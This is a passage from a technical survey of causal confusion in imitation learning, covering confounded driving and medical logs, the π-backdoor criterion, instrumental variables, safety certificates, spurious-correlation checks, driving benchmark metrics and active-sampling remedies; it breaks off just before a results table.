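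Later work builds on the theorem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies how far one must go beyond observation to distinguish explanations that fit the same history. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) applies a similar argument to training, and constructs worst cases in which a system that learns to predict observations perfectly may be unable to predict the effects of interventions. Behaviour cloning is this kind of training because it only predicts recorded actions.

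Despite the theorem, some questions about interventions can be answered from a particular log alone, and others with the help of outside knowledge. Much of the chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues is about combining a log with partial knowledge of what causes what, usually drawn as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

### When imitation can succeed with different observations

A developer who only wants to match the expert may not need to know how much harm each action does. If the clone's actions relate to the causes of harm in the same way as the expert's, it will do the same harm. The harm can differ when the expert observed something the clone cannot. In world B, a perfect clone that cannot observe frailty would give the drug to a random half of the patients. It would harm at least 32.5% of all patients, compared with the doctor's 20%, even if the standard treatment never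 harmed a robust patient.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a similar case with drone videos of motorway traffic. The videos show the positions and speeds of cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver watches. This light influences the driver's action, unlike the dashboard light, which only comes on with the brakes. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the expert always gets a reward of 1. A clone that exactly reproduces the recorded link between traffic and action gets 0.5 on average, no better than guessing.

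The $\pi$-backdoor criterion is a test for whether imitation can work. It applies to a single decision and requires you to know the causal graph, but not the strengths of the causes.

1. Remove every arrow that leaves the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome must then come from shared causes.
2. Look for a set $Z$ of variables that the learner can observe and that blocks all these connections. Including a shared cause in $Z$ blocks the path through it, but including a shared effect of two variables can open a path between them.
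3. If such a set exists, train the clone on $Z$ alone, so that $\pi(a \mid z) = P(a \mid z)$. It will produce the same distribution of outcomes as the expert.

If no such set exists, no policy computed from the log is guaranteed to match the expert in every model that fits the graph. The test fails in the drone example because the learner cannot observe the tail light, which affects both the driver's action and how well that action turns out. If the light affected only the action, the positions and speeds would be enough. The test always succeeds when the learner observes everything the expert used and there is no hidden confounder, so ordinary cloning is justified in that case.

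Extra observations can make a clone worse. In another driving experiment, Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether a car in the left lane was braking. That car responded to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome. The expert's speed did not depend on the weather, but the speed of a clone that used the left-lane car's braking did. The distance between the clone's outcomes and the expert's, where zero means identical, was 0.2937 with this input and 0.0018 without it. The researchers knew the true causal graph because they had designed the example, but developers with a real log would have to supply the graph themselves, and one missing arrow could reverse the conclusion about whether to include an input.

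Even when the test fails, the actual probabilities in a log sometimes allow imitation. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm looks for a recorded variable through which the action has all its effect on the outcome, then searches for a policy that gives this variable the same distribution as the expert did. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a complete version of the test for several actions in a row. Its example is a log of driving scenes that lacks the sound of car horns. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends the test to causes that matter only in some circumstances.

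Matching the expert and estimating harm are separate problems, and a developer may be able to solve either one without the other.

### What extra knowledge buys

Choosing actions at random breaks the link between the action and every hidden cause, which is why medical trials and website experiments do it. Randomising even a small share of the actions helps. If the doctor tossed a coin for 100 of the 1,000 patients and marked those records, about 50 would get the drug. About five of them would come to harm in world A, and about 25 in world B. That difference would show which world the doctor was in, but only because part of the live test took place while the data was being recorded. In world B, about 22 of the 25 patients harmed would be frail patients who would not otherwise have received the drug.

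**Recorded reasons.** When the log includes the doctor's reasons and there is overlap, developers can remove the confounding by reweighting. Suppose the doctor is less strict than in world B, giving the drug to 90% of robust patients and 10% of frail ones. There are 500 patients of each type, and the drug again harms 10% of the robust and 90% of the frail. The log then contains 450 robust patients who got the drug, of whom 45 came to harm, and 50 frail patients who got it, of whom 45 also came to harm. The raw harm rate is 90 out of 500, or 18%. Dividing each case by the probability of its treatment gives

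$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{45}{0.9} + \frac{45}{0.1}\right) = \frac{50 + 450}{1000} = 50\%,$$

which is the correct answer. Each frail patient who got the drug counts ten times, standing in for the nine who did not. The estimate therefore depends heavily on 50 people, and with a rarer exception it would depend on even fewer.

**Known action probabilities.** The calculation above uses frailty only to find the probability of treatment. If software chose the action and stored the probability it used, 0.9 or 0.1, developers could get the same answer without a record of frailty. The stored probability must account for everything that influenced the choice. Dividing every case by the average probability of getting the drug, 0.5, would give the misleading 18% again. Human drivers and doctors do not record such probabilities, and estimating them from the log again requires assuming that no reason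 for the choice is missing from it. This method is called importance weighting, and for whole trajectories it uses the weight $\rho$ from the previous section.

**A limit on the confounder.** A developer who cannot rule out hidden reasons may still know that they cannot be very strong. In the original log, the drug harmed 10% of those who got it. Suppose experts agree that the patients who did not get it would be between half and twice as vulnerable to it. Then $q$ lies between 5% and 20%, and the harm from giving everyone the drug lies between 7.5% and 15%, which is better than the present 20%. The conclusion holds until the factor reaches three. World B requires a factor of nine, and doctors might be able to say whether such a difference is plausible. Developers cannot get the limit from the log, but they can calculate how wrong their assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

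**Instrumental variables.** An instrument is a recorded variable that shifts the action, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses airline tickets as an example. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so an algorithm may infer that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they change ticket prices but not how much people want to travel. If fares are 10 euros higher when fuel is expensive and the airline sells 20 fewer seats, each extra euro reduces sales by two seats.

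Shao and colleagues use the same principle to clone experts from confounded logs. They distinguish what the expert knows but the log omits, such as a seasonal event, from noise that nobody observes at the time, such as a gust of wind that disturbs both a drone's position and its recorded action. They assume that this noise is simply added to the expert's intended action and that noise $k$ steps apart is independent. What happened up to $k$ steps ago can then serve as an instrument. With $h_t$ for the recorded history up to step $t$, the method looks for a policy that satisfies

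$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0.$$

The policy's actions must equal the recorded actions on average across all moments that share the same older history. Current noise is unrelated to that older history, so it averages out. The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model to predict the next $k$ steps from the older history, then trains the policy on the model's predictions. It needs no live run, and the history gives it some indication of what the expert knew.

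In simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robot tasks, DML-IL came closer to the expert than the other methods. Plain cloning on the pricing task did about as badly as acting at random. The advantage shrank as $k$ rose from 1 to 20, because older history is less informative about the present. Shao and colleagues prove that, over $H$ steps, the policy falls short of a deterministic expert by at most

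$$H^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the training error, $\nu$ grows as the instrument weakens, $c$ depends on the noise, and $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. Even with unlimited data and no training error, the $\delta$ term remains. The value of $k$ generally cannot be verified from data, and the researchers warn that the method does not suit much of healthcare, where the effects of hidden causes are often not additive. Without the additive assumption, they note, one can only put bounds on the effect.

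### A safety certificate for partly unknown dynamics

Jing and Nakahira use such causal methods to restrict what a policy may do while it runs. In their setting, a hidden variable $w$, such as how slippery the road is, affected the driver's actions and what the car did next. The frequency of the next state in the log is

$$P_{\text{log}}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\sum_w P(w \mid s)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s,w)\,P(s' \mid s,a,w)}{\sum_w P(w \mid s)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s,w)},$$

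whereas a policy that cannot observe $w$ will face

$$P_{\text{live}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_w P(w \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,w).$$

The log over-represents the road conditions in which the driver chose action $a$. Because the log does not contain $w$, nobody can recover the car's full behaviour for each value of $w$, but the certificate requires only the live average.

It starts from a reference policy $\pi$. Let $Q(s,a,k)$ be the probability that the car stays safe for the remaining $k$ steps if it takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The controller may take an action only if

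$$Q(s,a,k) \ge \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,Q(s,a',k).$$

The right-hand side is the chance of staying safe if the car followed $\pi$ from now on. An allowed action never lowers this chance on average. If the chance is above $1-\epsilon$ at the start, the average chance of staying safe to the end if $\pi$ takes over at any later step is still at least $1-\epsilon$. At least one action is always allowed, because the safest action is at least as safe as the average one. The controller picks the allowed action closest to the one that a separate policy, designed for performance, would choose.

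The guarantee depends on several assumptions.

- The hidden variable may depend on the past only through the current recorded state. Worn tyres would break this assumption if the state did not reveal them, since they last for the whole trip and earlier skids would be evidence of them.
- The reference policy must be safe enough at the start. The certificate preserves a good chance of safety but cannot create one.
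- The values of $Q$ must be correct for live conditions, so developers need a way to remove the confounding from the log.

Jing and Nakahira suggest using a recorded mediator $m$, a variable that carries the whole effect of the action. When a driver brakes, for instance, the pedal might affect the car's speed only through the pressure in the brakes. If slipperiness does not affect that pressure directly, developers can calculate

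$$P_{\text{live}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_m P(m \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} P(s' \mid s,a',m)\,P(a' \mid s),$$

and every term on the right comes from the log. This is called front-door adjustment. It still needs a form of overlap, because the pressure must vary somewhat for the same pedal position. The guarantee is also an average over the states the car may reach, so the chance of staying safe in a particular state can be much lower.

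Jing and Nakahira tested the certificate on a simulated car with changing speed limits and hidden road slipperiness. Drivers in the log braked harder on slippery roads. Over ten steps, the controller kept the chance of safety at or above the required 80%. A standard safety controller that relied on the log's frequencies did not, even though it met its own safety condition. Jing and Nakahira gave their controller an unbiased $Q$-function instead of learning one from the log, so the experiment supports the rule for choosing actions but does not test the harder step of estimating $Q$ from confounded data.

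## Finding spurious correlations in the data

A spurious correlation is an association in the log that does not reflect a cause and may disappear once the policy acts. The link between the dashboard light and braking is an example. Both the light and a pedestrian in the road predict what the driver does, so training does not favor relying on the pedestrian over the light. Developers who cannot run the policy have to look for such associations in the data, which is easier if they know how the associations arise.

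### Four sources

A nuisance feature is a recorded input that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it. In driving data, a dashboard light that turns on because the driver brakes is one example. The driver's previous action is often another, since someone who was braking a tenth of a second ago is probably still braking.

Two recorded features can also be correlated because of a hidden common cause. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of brightness and traffic in driving data. Human activity, which the car does not record, makes roads busy by day and quiet at night. A policy may therefore treat darkness as a sign of an empty road, and fail on a night when a special event fills the streets. This confounder links two parts of what the policy observes, whereas those in the previous section influenced an action and its outcome.

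Selective recording can create an association that does not exist in the world. Suppose it rains on 20% of trips and the driver brakes hard on 10%, whatever the weather. To save storage, the car keeps only the 28% of trips with rain or hard braking. Every dry trip in the log then includes hard braking, but only 10% of the wet ones do, so a policy might learn to brake hard on dry roads. Rain and hard braking both affect whether a trip is kept, and Deng and colleagues call such a shared effect a collider.

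The last source of spurious correlations is chance. If a log contains ten emergency stops and the images show 1,000 yes-or-no details, each present half the time, about one detail will be present at all ten stops by luck. Ten more stops would probably include some without that detail. More trips of the same kind would not remove the correlations from the other sources, because their causes would remain.

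### Policies that can see the previous action

The dashboard light example comes from de Haan and colleagues. They imagine two networks with the same architecture, one trained on a view of the windscreen and dashboard, the other on the same view with the dashboard covered. Both fit the log well, but only the second drives well, because the first brakes only when the light is on, and the light stays off until the car brakes.

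The effect was studied in simulation by training experts on five tasks and recording their behaviour. The tasks were MountainCar (a weak car that has to rock its way out of a valley), the one-legged hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One clone received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. The other clone received random noise in its place or, in the Atari games, the unmarked screen.

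The clone that received the previous action as input and the clone that didn't both had almost no error on held-out data. Given more demonstrations, the clone without the previous action approached the expert's reward. The clone with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the held-out loss and the reward, so selecting the clone with the lower held-out loss would have picked the worse player.

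A policy can match recorded data closely just by repeating the previous action. If a driver makes ten decisions a second and changes action every two seconds on average, such a policy is right 95% of the time. But if the car is standing still, it will never set off. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem: a car trained by imitation stops, for example at a traffic light, and often stays there. According to *BPP* (2026), adding past observations often makes robot imitation worse too, partly because the policy copies past actions and partly because long histories contain other irrelevant patterns.

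The driving comparison quoted in the first section comes from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The expert was the navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which supplied 2.5 million training frames. The policies received the front camera image and an overhead drawing of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions the drawing also showed the car's own recent path. The researchers ran each policy ten times at each of eight unfamiliar locations.

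| Top of the drawing | Recent path shown | Perplexity on held-out data | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North | No | 0.969 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North | Yes | 0.853 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

With both kinds of drawing, adding the path improved (lowered) the perplexity but raised the number of collisions. The spread is so wide that either pair of rows alone would be weak evidence, but the two pairs agree. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting to the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues call it strong evidence of causal confusion. The figures show the pattern clearly, but they fit both explanations.

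### Searching for the true causes

De Haan and colleagues propose to learn one policy for each possible set of causes and then find out which policy works. They describe a set of causes by a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones, where $G_i = 1$ means that feature $i$ influences the expert. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ such lists, each standing for a causal graph. A single network covers all of them:

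$$\pi_G(x) = f_\phi\big([x \odot G,\; G]\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which sets every feature outside $G$ to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a masked feature from one whose value is zero. Training pairs each example with a random $G$ and uses only the log.

The search for the right $G$ does not. In one version, the researchers run $\pi_G$ for an episode and record its total reward. In the other, they run a mixture of the policies, pick out the states where the policies disagree most, and ask an expert what to do there. Trying every graph would be hopeless for Pong, where they compressed the screen to 30 numbers and so had over a billion candidates. They instead fit a weight $w_i$ to each feature and draw new graphs with probability

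$$p(G) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i G_i\Big),$$

so that each trial provides information about every feature.

On MountainCar and the hopper, the search identified the true causes within tens of episodes. A competing method that practises in the environment needed about 1,500 episodes to match it on the hopper. The version that queries the expert needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on the hopper. In the Atari games, however, expert queries were ineffective, and only the version with rollouts worked.

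As noted in the first section, both versions need a simulator or a live trial. Held-out loss cannot replace the reward, because in Pong the policy with the nuisance feature had the lower held-out loss.

The method also assumes that each number describes one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three numbers that describe MountainCar, the average reward after expert queries dropped from −140 to −165. Real camera images are harder to handle. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a search for causes into a robot policy whose image encoding has 153,600 numbers, far too many to search through all the graphs.

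An alternative is to run statistical tests on the log, such as checking which features still help to predict the action when the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, measuring the information each feature carries about the expert's action.

| Feature | Information about the action (bits) | Same, once the past is known (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
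| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The nuisance feature carries more information than one of the two real causes. Once the past is known, all three features carry almost no information, so the test would reject the real causes too. In this simulator, the previous state and action determine the current state, so the current state adds no information to the past. Roads are less predictable, but a driving log also contains features that the past determines, such as a fixed destination.

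Samsami and colleagues had more success with a different test on the log, Granger causality, which comes from time-series statistics. It counts a feature as a cause of the car's speed if removing the feature's history from all the available information makes predictions of future speed worse. Of 128 features learned from overhead images, the test selected two. In the driving simulator CARLA, a policy that used these two for its speed reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods.

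The test identifies true causes only if the log includes every variable that may influence speed. If the log omits the pedestrian and the brake pedal, the dashboard light helps predict that the car will slow down, so the light would pass the test. The evidence that the two chosen features were good also came from simulated driving, which the test was meant to replace.

### The dispute over covariate shift

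Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that such policies fail but reject the causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that the log contains both, so nothing is hidden, and

$$P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s).$$

Drivers who happened to meet a situation acted just as they would have if someone had put them in it. With unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert's rule, behaviour cloning would recover that rule.

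On this account, the failure comes from feedback and covariate shift, another name for the distribution shift described earlier. A policy that copies the previous action makes few errors on the recorded data, mostly when the driver changes action. If the policy brakes by mistake, braking becomes its next input, so it keeps braking. The underlying problem is then too little data or too limited a network.

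To support this, Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on common benchmarks from 25 trajectories each. On MountainCar the clone scored −107.8 against the expert's −99.6, and on the hopper 3,258 against 3,554. They also repeated earlier experiments in which clones had performed poorly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and report reasonable results with better optimisation and other networks. This is good evidence that some published failures are avoidable, but weaker evidence about real roads, because Spencer and colleagues themselves consider these benchmarks too easy to reproduce the compounding errors of real driving.

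They also show when small errors stay small. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the clone and the expert visit any state. With the error rate $\epsilon$, trip length $H$ and cost of a single mistake $u$ from the first section, the clone's excess cost is at most

$$\min(H\,C\,u\,\epsilon,\; H^2\epsilon).$$

For the one-minute trip with $H = 600$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the general bound was 36. If $C = 10$ and $u = 1$, the bound falls to 0.6. If the clone reaches a state that the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite and the bound is 36 again. The paper's remedy gives more weight to recorded states that the clone visits often, but it requires a simulator to identify those states.

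Spencer and colleagues concede that if there were an unrecorded cause, de Haan and colleagues would be right that cloning fails even with unlimited data. When all the causes are recorded, the dispute matters most for what developers should do next, which depends on whether the log contains cases in which the feature would predict the wrong action. The previous action differs from the current one whenever the driver changes what they are doing, so more data and a better network may solve the problem.

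Sometimes the data contain no examples that break a spurious correlation. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot policies that learned to pack fast food. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one first, so whenever a single burger remained on the table, the fries came next. When the researchers varied the task, the policies skipped the burger they should have packed and reached for the fries. More demonstrations with the same start would not have corrected this. The problem can be described as a lack of coverage in the log or as the policy learning the wrong cause, but either way, correcting it requires examples with a different start.

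### Open-loop and closed-loop scores in driving

Researchers have since compared held-out scores with driving performance for many more systems. The traditional open-loop score is the L2 error, the distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at Bosch, collected published results for seven systems and compared each system's L2 error with its score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always goes with better driving. With only seven systems, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-lowest driving score.

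A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, scores each four-second plan on what would happen if the car followed it:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ penalises collisions that are the car's fault and $DAC$ penalises leaving the drivable area, and either can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms measure comfort, progress along the route and the margin before a collision. NAVSIM is still open-loop, because other road users follow their recorded paths and the car never acts on what it would see after following its own plan.

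Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score, so a well-designed open-loop measure can be informative. The collision term alone reached only 0.45, while progress alone reached 0.83. The low collision correlation is partly due to the benchmarks. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little to rank, and Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive, the best system on collisions, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, apparently because it drove too cautiously.

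Driving systems that score well on NAVSIM can still fail at ordinary turns. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving systems on such turns at junctions. Four systems planned 86–95% of the turns successfully on NAVSIM. When the same four had to drive the turns in simulators built from real recordings, they passed only 9–68%, depending on the system and simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient there. In the failures, the car most often left the road or hit something beside it, and other vehicles were rarely involved.

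Gao and colleagues then changed the car's heading and position. Rotating it by 4° at the entrance to the junction, towards the side on which a system was vulnerable, made between a fifth and a third of previously successful turns fail. Moving it 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. They also reran failed turns, correcting each plan by the car's current heading error. This rescued 7 of 10 turns for one system and 9 of 19 for another. Corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued none for the first system and two for the second.

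These results support the position of Spencer and colleagues. Inside a junction, one system planned a path more than a metre off the human driver's on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself. But the experiments do not show which parts of the image the systems relied on, so a spurious cue could still have contributed to the first small error.

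*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Open-loop scores often penalise a plan that differs from the human's but is just as good, and they usually leave out the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop scores also depend on the controller that turns a plan into steering. A gap between the two scores is therefore not enough to show causal confusion. The scores are still related, however. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a test of vision-language models as drivers, finds rank correlations with closed-loop driving of 0.664 for its most basic open-loop tasks and 0.418 for those that require more reasoning.

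Closed-loop benchmarks also have faults. On HUGSIM, a simulator used by Gao and colleagues, a replay of the human's drive scores 0.88 on empty roads but 0.15 once the simulator inserts other vehicles, because a replay cannot react to them. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, report a strong trade-off between comfort and good driving under Bench2Drive's comfort measure, but it disappears when they correct the measure and compare systems at the same speed. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, which is sensible when a simulator is available. Without one, developers need more from the recorded data than an average score.

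### Checks that need no rollout

Three checks can show whether a policy may be relying on a particular feature. Suppose a log contains 10,000 frames, recorded at ten frames per second, with 100 two-second braking episodes. The dashboard light responds one frame late, so it is off in the first frame of each episode and still on in the first frame after the driver releases the pedal. The light and the action therefore disagree in 200 frames and agree in the other 9,800.

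Developers can mask a suspect feature, such as an indicator light, train a second policy without it and compare the two policies. The second policy may perform better even if its loss on held-out data is higher, as happened in Pong. It is more useful to compare the frames on which the policies choose different actions, because a person can judge which action is right.

This check fails if something else in the image reveals the same information, such as the nose of the car dipping under braking. Masking can also remove a real cause. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed information about the car's own motion, such as its speed, from UniAD, and the average error rose from 0.46 to 1.03 metres. A policy needs to know the car's speed to drive well, but it can also use the speed just to continue as before, and the rise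 in error doesn't show how much each use contributed.

One way to check for a spurious correlation is to predict the action from the suspected feature alone. In the example, always predicting "no braking" is right on 80% of frames, and predicting from the light alone is right on 98%. If the full policy is also right on about 98%, its score is no evidence that it uses the road ahead.

Li and colleagues tested how well a small network could plan without cameras on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. The network received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading angle and driving command, and had an average error of 0.35 metres. Two full systems that also used cameras, VAD and UniAD, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres. The small network did well partly because 73.9% of the data shows cars driving straight ahead. VAD's plans hardly got worse when the researchers gave it blank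 images, but it planned absurd paths when they set its speed input to 100 metres per second. The small network and UniAD did differ in how often their planned paths hit the kerb, at 2.93% and 1.59% respectively.

A feature that predicts the recorded action well by itself is not necessarily spurious. A red traffic light, for example, predicts braking because it causes drivers to brake. Someone therefore has to know which features are causes. Testing features one at a time also misses shortcuts that combine several features, each of which predicts little by itself.

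Developers can set aside the 200 frames in which the light and the driver's action differ, and score the policies on them separately.

| Policy | 9,800 frames that agree | 200 frames that disagree | All 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: brake when the light is on | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Sound: brake for what is on the road | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The overall score favours the shortcut, although a car that used it would never start to brake. The 200 frames make up only 2% of the log, so failing on all of them lowers the score by only two percentage points. Partial reliance on the shortcut is just as easy to overlook, because a policy that is right on 99% of the ordinary frames and half of the 200 also scores 98% overall.

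In practice the contrast will be less clear, because human drivers do not react at exactly the same moment each time. A sound policy may brake a frame or two earlier or later than the driver did and be scored as wrong on these frames. Developers could accept predictions within half a second of the driver's action. They should also count episodes, not just frames. The 200 frames here come from 100 separate episodes, but if they came from only five, one unusual episode could change the score by up to 20 percentage points.

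All three checks require someone to name the feature. If nobody suspects the light, nobody masks it, so both policies in a masking test can still see it and comparing them will not reveal that they share the shortcut. Nobody measures how well the light alone predicts braking either, and the 200 frames that would reveal the shortcut remain scattered among the other 9,800, where they look like ordinary errors. Developers can test every separately recorded quantity, such as speed or pedal position, but they have no complete list of the features in a camera image.

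The network that de Haan and colleagues train with random masks may help find spurious correlations. Their disagreement score needs rollouts only because they apply it to states the policies reach by themselves. Developers could calculate the score on recorded frames and inspect those where the masked policies differ most, though de Haan and colleagues did not test this. The score would not have exposed the fault in the burger demonstrations, because no recorded episode began with one burger. Even a developer who suspected the fault would have had no disagreeing cases to score.

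## Reweighting, masking and adding training examples

Developers can give more weight in training to logged cases in which a spurious feature predicts the wrong action. If the log contains no such cases, they have to hide the feature from the policy or create examples in which it varies.

### Active sampling

Standard offline training draws examples uniformly, so events that make up 2% of a log make up about 2% of what the network learns from. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is a main reason for causal confusion. The network learns the shortcut first, because it fits nearly every example. The examples that contradict it may start to matter only when the loss on the ordinary ones is close to zero. Active sampling draws informative examples more often, without adding data or changing the loss function. Gupta and colleagues combine it with conservative Q-learning:

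1. Train several Q-networks on the same transitions, each with its own targets. Sample uniformly for the first epoch, because untrained networks give unreliable scores.
2. Give each transition $i$ a score $u_i$ that measures how much the networks disagree about an action in that state. The action can be the recorded one or the one with the highest estimated value.
3. Draw the next training batch with probabilities $p_i = u_i / \sum_j u_j$.
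4. Recompute all the scores after every few updates (four or eight in the experiments), because they change as the networks learn.

The measure of disagreement is the variance of the networks' advantage estimates. An advantage is the value of an action compared with a weighted average over all actions in that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \frac{e^{Q(s,a')}}{\sum_{a''} e^{Q(s,a'')}}\,Q(s,a').$$

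Comparing the Q-values themselves would be misleading, because two networks' Q-values can differ by a constant and still lead to the same actions. For example, one network might assign 10 to going and 8 to stopping, while another assigns 110 and 108. Their values for going differ by 100, but both give it an advantage of 0.24. If the second network instead assigned 108 to going and 110 to stopping, its advantage for going would be −1.76, and the variance of that advantage across the two networks would be 1.

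Gupta and colleagues also tried the temporal-difference error as a score. This error is the gap between $Q(s,a)$ and its target $y$, and it is large wherever a network's value estimates are inconsistent with each other.

Suppose 2% of the examples break a spurious correlation. A uniform batch of 32 then contains none of them with probability $0.98^{32}$, or 52%. If their scores are 20 times higher than those of other examples, their share of each batch rises to

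$$\frac{0.02 \times 20}{0.02 \times 20 + 0.98} = 29\%,$$

or about nine in 32. Gupta and colleagues used larger batches, of 512 or 2,048, so nearly every uniform batch would include some such examples. With batches of that size, the benefit comes from giving these examples more influence on each update.

### Results in three simulated tasks

In Traffic-World, a car on a small grid has to follow other vehicles through a traffic light. Like a brake light, a tile in the corner of the image turns yellow whenever the vehicle in front is stopped or blocked. A policy that uses only the tile chooses the best action on 98% of the data from 7,000 episodes. It fails when the car is first in the queue at a red light, because the tile is then grey.

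With uniform sampling, the agent needed four times as many training steps as an agent whose images did not include the tile. With active sampling, it learned about as fast as that agent, though results with the temporal-difference score varied widely between runs. Gupta and colleagues did not give the algorithm any information about which feature was spurious. Even so, after the first epoch, transitions in which the tile was yellow but the recorded driver rightly moved forward had variance scores at about the 98th percentile.

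The second task was a maze. The goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in another 200. Active sampling matched uniform sampling's best reward in half the training steps, but both ended at a similar level in mazes with random goals. The less successful agents could still find their way to the top-right corner of difficult mazes, so they had learned to navigate but not to identify where the goal was.

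The third task was the Atari racing game Enduro, with the previous action shown on the screen. Here too, active sampling raised the final reward, by about 40% over uniform sampling. Active sampling from 70% of the data did better than uniform sampling from all of it. Gupta and colleagues infer that collecting more data of the same kind would probably not resolve the confusion. When they saved computation by rescoring only the transitions in the current batch, the final reward was slightly lower and training took twice as many steps, because many scores were out of date.

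The researchers chose Enduro after training agents on 20 Atari games with and without the previous action on the screen. Agents showed this kind of confusion in only a few of the games. The Enduro result is therefore evidence that active sampling can help where confusion occurs, but it doesn't show how often developers will need it.

Better estimates of uncertainty made the method work better. Gupta and colleagues trained a group of three Q-networks and a group of ten on the same batches, chosen using only one group's scores. The group of three learned faster when the batches were chosen using the larger group's scores instead of its own, and the group of ten learned more slowly when they were chosen using the smaller group's scores. The difference shrank if both groups first trained for longer on uniformly sampled batches.

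The sampling procedure uses only the log, but the experiments also relied on live runs. Gupta and colleagues measured the reward in simulation after every epoch and trained until it stopped rising, because the loss does not indicate when to stop. A developer without a simulator could use the sampling procedure but not this stopping rule.

Even so, faster learning may help that developer. In the maze task, Gupta and colleagues estimate that test results on the same mix of goals as the log would have levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps. A developer who stopped then would have had a much better policy for random goals with active sampling than with uniform sampling.

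### Weights from a model that sees only the shortcut

If developers already suspect a particular shortcut, they can find the examples that break it more directly. They train a small model on the suspected feature alone and give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. In the log of 10,000 frames from the previous section, a model that sees only the dashboard light would be wrong on the 200 frames where the light and the driver's action disagree. The shortcut policy makes 200 errors on the whole log and the sound policy makes 300, so ordinary training would prefer the shortcut. Counting the 200 frames more than once reverses this:

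| Weight on the 200 frames | Weighted errors, shortcut | Weighted errors, sound policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 400 | 306 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 324 |

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to policies that copy their own previous action. Their small model $\psi$ predicts the driver's action from earlier actions, without any images, and its error determines the weight of each frame:

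$$w_t = f\Big(\big(\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \dots) - a_t\big)^2\Big).$$

The function $f$ never decreases, so larger errors never lead to smaller weights. In the driving experiments, it gave a weight of 5 to the 10% of frames with the largest errors and a weight of 1 to the others. Frames with large errors tend to be moments when the driver responds to something new, such as a light turning green. The policy then trains on recent images by behaviour cloning with these weights. The extra step took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset.

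Wen and colleagues tested the method in CARLA's hardest traffic setting. The table gives averages over 100 test drives, first for policies given the car's speed as an input and then for policies without it.

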